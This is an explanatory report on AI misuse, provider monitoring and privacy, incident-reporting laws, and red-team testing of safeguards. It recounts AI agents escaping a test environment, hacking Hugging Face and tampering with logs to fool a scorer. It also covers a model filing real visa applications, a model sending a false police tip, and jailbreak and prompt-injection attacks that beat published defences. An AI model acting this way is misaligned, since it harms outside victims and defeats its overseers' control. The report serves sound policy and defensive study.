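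Hacking has changed more. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. Google later described what it believes was the first AI-developed zero-day exploit it had seen in an attacker's hands (a zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker). Google thinks it may have prevented a large attack by finding the exploit first. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into the systems of at least 14 of them.

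Even a small amount of AI use can expose an operation that relies mostly on people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. They wrote much of what the centre published, so a search for AI-written text would have missed it, but the operatives had used ChatGPT to help run the campaign.

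#### How long misuse lasted

The reports rarely give the dates of the first misuse, the first alarm and the ban, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical delay. The durations they do give are not reassuring. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although the classifiers limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models.

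Influence operations can be easier to catch early because their operators often use a model to plan the campaign and write posts before anyone else sees them. Most of the influence content Anthropic found had little or no real audience. The main exceptions were operations that could broadcast through state media.

#### What happened after the bans

All three companies ban or disable accounts and use what they learn to improve their safeguards. This makes misuse harder, but a determined group can often continue. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to this campaign.

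Refusals have similar limits. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

#### What outsiders cannot check

Some findings involve evidence that the public can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers say they were falsely presented as affiliated with it. Anthropic also publishes web domains, social media accounts and other indicators that security teams can look for.

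The conversations stay private, so outsiders mostly have to trust the companies about who the attackers were and what the model did for them. Sometimes the company also relies on the attacker's word. For example, the Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of attack is. Some cases serve the company's own interests. Anthropic accuses competitors of stealing its models' abilities, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself. The accusations may well be true, but they are harder to take on trust than a report about a romance scam,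 where the company has less at stake.

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it reported. This good news is also hard to interpret, because stronger safeguards may have driven attackers away, or the remaining attackers may have been better at hiding. Anthropic plainly admits some failures, which makes the report more credible. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied across many sessions and nothing intervened.

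### Logs and privacy

A classifier can block a message without storing it, but investigators need logs of earlier conversations to find out what else the user did. For instance, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Linking accounts requires other personal data, such as payment details and internet addresses. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who do not.

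The privacy objection is serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. A company that keeps those conversations might misuse them, lose them to hackers or have to give them to a government.

Anthropic's own report shows how much an investigator can see. In it, Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic describes what those customers sent, including surveillance data about a person in Chengdu and working login details for a Russian government database. The customers thought they were using another company's model, so they had no reason to consider what Anthropic might store.

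Defenders of monitoring can reply that software does nearly all the reading. In the worked example, people would read only 186 of 10 million conversations. The account screen also protects privacy in one way, by cutting the number of harmless conversations that people read from about 10,000 a day to 100. But it requires examining more data about each flagged user, so some loss of privacy remains.

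Providers can also study conversations without showing them to analysts. In one form of privacy-preserving analysis, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups above a minimum size. This method could reveal a new scam run by hundreds of people. It is much worse at finding a lone attacker, because the minimum size that protects individuals' privacy also hides rare events.

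Deleting logs sooner leaves less for a thief or a government to take, but it also makes slow attacks harder to reconstruct. If a provider deleted everything after a week, an investigator looking into the bird flu researcher would see only the most recent week of a project that lasted several weeks.

A better compromise is to monitor people more closely when they want access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that providers can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, and that they need to retain some data to identify misuse. A virologist might reasonably accept closer monitoring, but someone asking about a divorce should not have to. The compromise does little about scams, because they require only fluent, friendly writing.

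### Where providers cannot see

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the provider may see a single business customer in place of thousands of users it doesn't know. In early 2024, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, from the Center for American Progress, called the safety requirements for such businesses almost nonexistent. Providers now catch some misuse through these products, but they may still miss cases because they see too little. In the dating app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single conversation.

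Unauthorised resellers hide users more deliberately. Anthropic found one that passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Stolen API keys are worse because the attacker's requests appear to come from the key's rightful owner. Banning the account may cut off an innocent business, but the attack continues while the provider hesitates.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such contracts. The provider may still be able to screen messages as they arrive, but it cannot review them later to work out what an attacker was doing. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After the bans in May, its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

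Attackers can also divide a job among several providers, so no provider sees all of it. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies, which could then look for their own part of the scheme.

Providers cannot see how people use open-weight models on private computers, and developers cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run Chinese open-weight models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude, but the finished platform uses a local model and kept running.

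Someone other than the model provider has to notice these attacks, usually where the damage occurs. A bank may spot the payments from a scam, or a security firm may find AI-written malware while cleaning up after a break-in. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on such work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on what Google learns from Gemini. Investigators can catch attacks that no model provider saw, but only after the attacker has got in.

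## Reporting incidents to public authorities

A provider that finds someone misusing its model can ban the account and fix the safeguard without telling anyone outside the company, but incident reporting laws require it to report the worst cases to a public authority. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September, and requirements in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The US has no general federal requirement. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public.

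A reporting duty has five parts: the trigger (which events count), the deadline, the contents of the report, the rules on who may read it, and the follow-up. The trigger matters most, because a 24-hour deadline achieves little if hardly any events trigger it.

### Which events count

All three states use the same trigger, a "critical safety incident". SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds:

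- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

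The first three categories require actual harm. This was deliberate, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that cause harm. "Catastrophic risk" has the same narrow meaning here as in the rules on safety frameworks, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

In the EU, a "serious incident" triggers reporting. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" is important for attacks because a jailbroken chatbot seldom hurts anyone by itself, but gives an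 answer to a criminal who then does the harm.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The act's definition mentions neither. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the European Commission has separately interpreted serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but that this guidance isn't binding. A developer that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

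### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
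| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Anonymised public summary | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 | None in the code |

All three states require the developer to report an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's text.

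The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The deadline is probably shorter for infrastructure disruptions than for deaths because authorities can still limit the damage from, for example, a failing power grid.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a report can be on time and still arrive long after the incident itself. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a company on 1 March, and the police find the gang's chat logs and contact the model's provider on 22 March. Under the EU code, the provider has until 27 March to report, almost four weeks after the break-in. New York's "reasonable belief" standard prevents a different delay, in which a company keeps investigating for months and maintains that it has not yet "discovered"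 anything.

The state reports can be very short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that such a report would leave out most of what officials need to know, including how the company detected the problem and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

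The EU code requires much more detail than the states do. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. Later reports also analyze the root cause, including the inputs used and any "failures or circumventions" of safeguards. That analysis would include a jailbreak, whereas in the states a developer could describe the same incident without explaining how the attacker got past its safeguards.

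State reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. The exemption protects trade secrets, encourages candour and keeps attackers from using a report as a guide. But other developers may never learn about a weakness that their own models share. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but the public sees only the yearly summary. That summary is anonymised and aggregated, so it will contain very little if only one or two incidents qualify in a year.

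State laws require little follow-up. Officials must review developers' reports, but developers may choose whether to send corrections. Members of the public can also report incidents, and officials may choose whether to review those reports. Under the EU code, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that.

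### Four invented attacks

Four cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a stranger sends a woman an email containing hidden instructions, and her AI assistant forwards her mailbox to him. In the second, an extortion gang jailbreaks a model, uses it to break into 12 companies and demands $30 million. In the third, someone posts a universal jailbreak online, with no known victims. In the fourth, hackers copy a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers.

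| Attack | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection steals one user's mail | No report | Arguable; 15 days if it counts |
| Jailbreak used for extortion | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Published universal jailbreak, no known victim | No report | No incident report |
| Stolen weights | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Report within 5 days |

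The mailbox theft injures no one, so it falls far below the state threshold. In Europe, it is probably too small to be a "serious" cybersecurity breach. But the code's clause on fundamental rights doesn't require serious harm, only an infringement of obligations that protect those rights, and EU law protects personal data. Whether anyone infringed such an obligation would depend on how the company had secured the assistant. Merken and Scarcella point out that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, so the woman might hear about the theft anyway. But those notices may never reach anyone who works on AI safety.

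The extortion case should worry state legislators more. The gang's demands are far below $1 billion, but even a much larger loss might not count as a catastrophic risk. The definition covers cyberattacks and extortion only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the gang is overseeing it. The definition also covers a model that has "evaded the control" of its developer. An attorney general could argue that a jailbroken model has done this, but that reading is strained because the model is following its user's instructions. Other laws might make part of the incident public. For example, if a victim is a publicly traded US company and decides that the breach is material to investors, it must disclose the breach within four business days.

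Nobody has to report the published jailbreak as an incident, although early warning may help most in a case like this, because anyone can use the technique and there is still time to act before someone gets hurt. The EU code treats such an event as a near miss, which a developer reports only if it seems connected to a serious incident. The AI Office might still learn about it from model reports, which signatories must update as risks evolve, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's overview of the code.

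The state definition fails most clearly when a model's weights are stolen. The thief can train away the model's refusals, and no provider will see how the stolen copy is used. Under state law, the developer need not report the theft until it leads to death or injury, and by then the developer may be unable to link the harm to the stolen copy. Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft reportable even when it has not yet caused harm. This seems clearly right, because such thefts should be rare enough to add little paperwork, and authorities could start looking for the thief sooner.

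### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested the state threshold. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and admitted this publicly the next day.

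This was a control incident, because neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told the agents to do it. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena had already explained why the law might not apply. No one was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm and leaves only deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than elicit deception. But a reportable deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to show from a break-in with limited damage.

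On 26 August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, whose investigation OpenAI had limited in scope, reported that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with logs of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, although it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also illustrates a problem that Arnold and Llerena raise: officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to file one only if that deception occurred.

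Attacks would be no more likely to meet this definition. If a criminal had jailbroken a model and used it to break into Hugging Face, causing the same damage, the harm would still be too small. The deception category would fit even less well, because the criminal would be deceiving the developer and the model would only be following instructions. California would have even less basis for requiring a report than it did in July.

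A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a sensible aim, since the state would learn little about AI from a report of an employee's stolen laptop. But legislators wanted a reporting system for events like an AI system breaking out of a test and into another company. By the end of November, Fischer and Presta still knew of no such breakout that had clearly met the state definition, even though Anthropic, Google and Meta had also had incidents. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. With a threshold this high, a lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying.

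#### The European response

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question open, because the break-in arguably caused none of the harms that the act lists.

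The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. If it does, Europe's rules could miss incidents involving the newest models, which developers have often had the least time to safeguard.

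Companies have already handled different incidents differently. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office then sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*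 (2026). The power to demand answers may be more useful than the duty to report, because it does not depend on the company deciding that an incident was serious enough to report.

### Three kinds of delay

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

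Three delays can follow an incident: the time until the developer detects the event, the time until it notifies the people affected or the authorities, and the time until the public finds out. In Philadelphia, detection took more than two months. Notice followed within a couple of weeks at most, and the story also became public in October. Better monitoring would have helped much more than a shorter reporting deadline. Even a one-hour deadline would have made little difference, because it would have run only from detection in late September.

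OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished investigating. A strict deadline for notifying the government would have helped.

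Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A duty to file a confidential report would not have made the incident public any sooner.

If an attacker steals someone's email, the victim needs to know within hours so that she can change her passwords and warn her contacts. A regulator can wait a few days for a more accurate account. The public can often wait until the developer has fixed the weakness, since publishing sooner might help other attackers. Yet neither the state incident rules nor the EU code's reporting deadlines require the developer to tell the victim. She has to rely on data-breach laws, which may not cover what she lost.

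### The federal practices

In October, Anthropic also disclosed an incident involving a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

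The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for such systems. The practices follow an incident from start to finish:

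| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

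The agencies advise developers to give AI agents only the access they need, set criteria for incident severity, run drills, and create a channel for outsiders to report problems. The agencies also treat victims, government and the public as separate audiences, which the state laws do not.

Their definition of a control incident is much broader than the state trigger. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in control, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in easily meets this definition, and the visa applications probably do too.

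Attacks do not count as control incidents because the agent's action must be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a footnote, the agencies give prompt injections and intentional backdoors as examples of instructed actions, which they would not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if a fraudster's web page tells a shopping agent to hand over card details and the agent does so, this is not a control incident under the guidance.

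An agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative has a different problem from one that a criminal has fooled, and counting both kinds of incident together would make the statistics hard to interpret. But developers often can't tell them apart until they have checked the logs, and some incidents have both causes. For example, an attacker might inject an instruction to copy one file, and the agent might then break into a server that the attacker never mentioned.

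A better rule would be to report the event first and classify it later, and the federal government may yet adopt such a rule. Hoefer notes that the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents, so its process could cover attacks that the three agencies left out. For now, a developer that follows the practices exactly could be excellent at reporting what its agents do by themselves but still have no system for reporting what attackers make them do.

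### What GovAI proposes

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published seven recommendations for state and EU rules in September 2026:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
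6. Try out safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

GovAI was responding mainly to control incidents, but several of these measures would also help with attacks. Preserving data may be the most important, because investigators need logs to establish what caused an incident. However, this conflicts with the privacy arguments for deleting logs quickly. One compromise would be to keep default retention periods short but require developers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they suspect an incident.

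Attribution methods would help victims find out whose agent harmed them. OpenAI took responsibility for an attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had carried it out. In the meantime, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. A criminal would not come forward as OpenAI did, so a victim may need a technical way to trace the agent to a provider that can shut it off.

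Sharing lessons matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents, or to let independent outsiders investigate them. As a result, the first company attacked might be the only one to learn from the attack.

### Whether to report near misses

Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and authorities can learn from them with much less harm. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. A state that waits until 50 people have died will have very few cases to study and will get them too late.

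The most obvious objection is that authorities would receive too many reports. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A broad reading could include many of the attacks that a provider blocks. The hypothetical provider whose two screens catch about 86 attacks a day would then file more than 31,000 reports a year. A state office could not read them all, and the one report about a universal jailbreak might go unread among thousands about failed attempts to write phishing emails.

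The federal agencies use a tighter standard for control near misses, which must have created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. A similar test for attacks could depend on how far the attacker got. A blocked request would not count, but a universal jailbreak that worked on the live system would, even if only a researcher was known to have used it. An intruder who reached the servers holding a model's weights but failed to copy them would also count. A developer that confirms a flaw reported by an outside researcher would know enough to tell the authorities.

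Providers could report less serious events as periodic totals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many incidents because it costs less and lets companies concentrate on fixing the problem first. Where speed matters, they suggest a simple initial notice followed by a fuller report. With periodic reporting, the provider could state each quarter that it blocked about 7,800 attacks, list the main types, and describe separately the two or three that nearly succeeded.

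Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A useful report explains what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The states' exemptions from public-records laws do not provide immunity in court. A company's lawyers will therefore want its reports to be as brief and uninformative as the law allows, and the state laws allow very brief reports.

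A safe harbor could reduce that fear, but a generous one would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. A reasonable compromise would be to stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of a prompt and honest near-miss report, while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm using evidence other than the report. The protection should not cover companies that conceal a near miss or repeatedly report the same unfixed weakness. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much more candid the protection would make AI companies.

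Regulators would also have to interpret the number of reports carefully. A company with good monitoring will find more near misses than one that barely looks, so it will seem more dangerous if officials simply count reports. Arnold and Llerena note that companies also have a reason to do fewer or weaker risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. They add that companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A reporting duty that covers every developer would reduce that disadvantage, provided that someone also checks the companies that report nothing.

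## Repeated testing against known and new attacks

An incident report reaches the authorities only after an attack has worked or come close. Testers can find some of the same weaknesses earlier by attacking the system themselves. They have to keep testing after release, and in each round they check whether known attacks still fail and look for new ones that work.

### How a testing programme works

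There is no agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The AI Security Institute has proposed five principles in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The basic steps are fairly simple, though.

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website. Its testers first list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as the chatbot revealing another customer's balance or moving money without permission. If they made this list after seeing the results, they might be tempted to excuse a bad answer.

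The bank's own policies are a good source of forbidden outcomes. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that splits written policies into single prohibitions and generates requests that would violate one or more of them. It links each request to a clause, so testers can see which clauses they have not covered. Lu and colleagues tried it only on small, older models, but the bank's testers could keep the same kind of record by hand.

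Next, the testers decide which kinds of attacker to imitate and set a budget for each. Spending a few hours trying jailbreaks copied from the internet would show what a casual customer could do, but not what an organised gang could. The bank might therefore run 5,000 automated attempts and pay two specialists for 40 hours each.

The testers then attack the whole application, because its instructions, filters and connected documents all affect what the model does. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency did this for two public chatbots. The agency used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder versions, and judged each chatbot only by its answers, which are all a real user would see.

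The bank's testers should also send ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass every attack test. GovAI recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the safeguards may differ between them.

Graders decide which attacks succeeded, and the developer repairs the weaknesses. It helps if the testers hand over only some of the successful attacks and keep the rest secret. If the repaired chatbot blocks the attacks the developer saw but not the others, the developer probably hasn't fixed the underlying weakness.

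The testers then rerun the old attacks and add new ones, taken from incidents, outsiders' reports and recent research. They do this again whenever the bank changes the system. Goh and colleagues cite research in which harmless extra training, a document-search tool or a small change to the instructions made a system less safe.

### What a success rate implies

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

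| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts sounds excellent, but someone who can automate 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

If testers make n attempts and none succeed, the true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with this result, called the 95% upper bound, is the p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

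If the true success rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who fail 1,000 times therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who tries as many times would very probably succeed. To show that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the testers would need about 60,000 failed attempts.

Both calculations assume that real attacks resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not learn as they go. Neither assumption is safe.

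### Forecasting rare failures

Even without clever attackers, a model's chance of responding with the forbidden behaviour varies between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's "elicitation probability". If users send n different requests once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Often a few requests with unusually high probabilities account for most of the risk, and a small test is likely to miss them.

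Jones and colleagues estimate what a small test has missed. They measure the elicitation probability of each test request and extrapolate from the ten highest to larger numbers of requests. They find that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing the forbidden answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithm of the chance has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A developer could make this forecast before observing any failures.

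In tests on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation but still rough, since a factor of ten can separate a 5% risk from a 50% one. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

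Developers could also use the forecasts after release by tracking the highest probabilities in live use and acting when they rise. But Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt and that future requests resemble the tested ones. The method forecasts the effect of many more people asking similar things, so it can't predict what happens when someone invents a new kind of jailbreak.

### Attackers who adapt

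Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to attack models and uses what they find in its own tests. Its test questions stay private so that developers cannot train models on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated on 2 December 2026, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
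| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan's latest competition suggests that attempts are far from independent. In November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one success, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably matters a lot too. The 2.8% average overstates the success rate of most participants and understates that of the best ones,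 who can reuse whatever works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that attackers can overcome defences by adapting to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

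On the same benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against one defence, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Of four filters meant to detect attacks, the most resistant still let 71% through.

Fixed test sets make defences look better than they are because developers often build defences using known attacks and then test them on similar ones. The defence learns to recognise those attacks but may not stop others. This matters less in ordinary machine learning, where new data usually resemble the training data, than in security, where attackers deliberately look for attacks unlike those used to build the defence.

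People were also better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, people collectively succeeded 100% of the time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues therefore want AI companies to keep using human testers and to tell those testers how the defences work.

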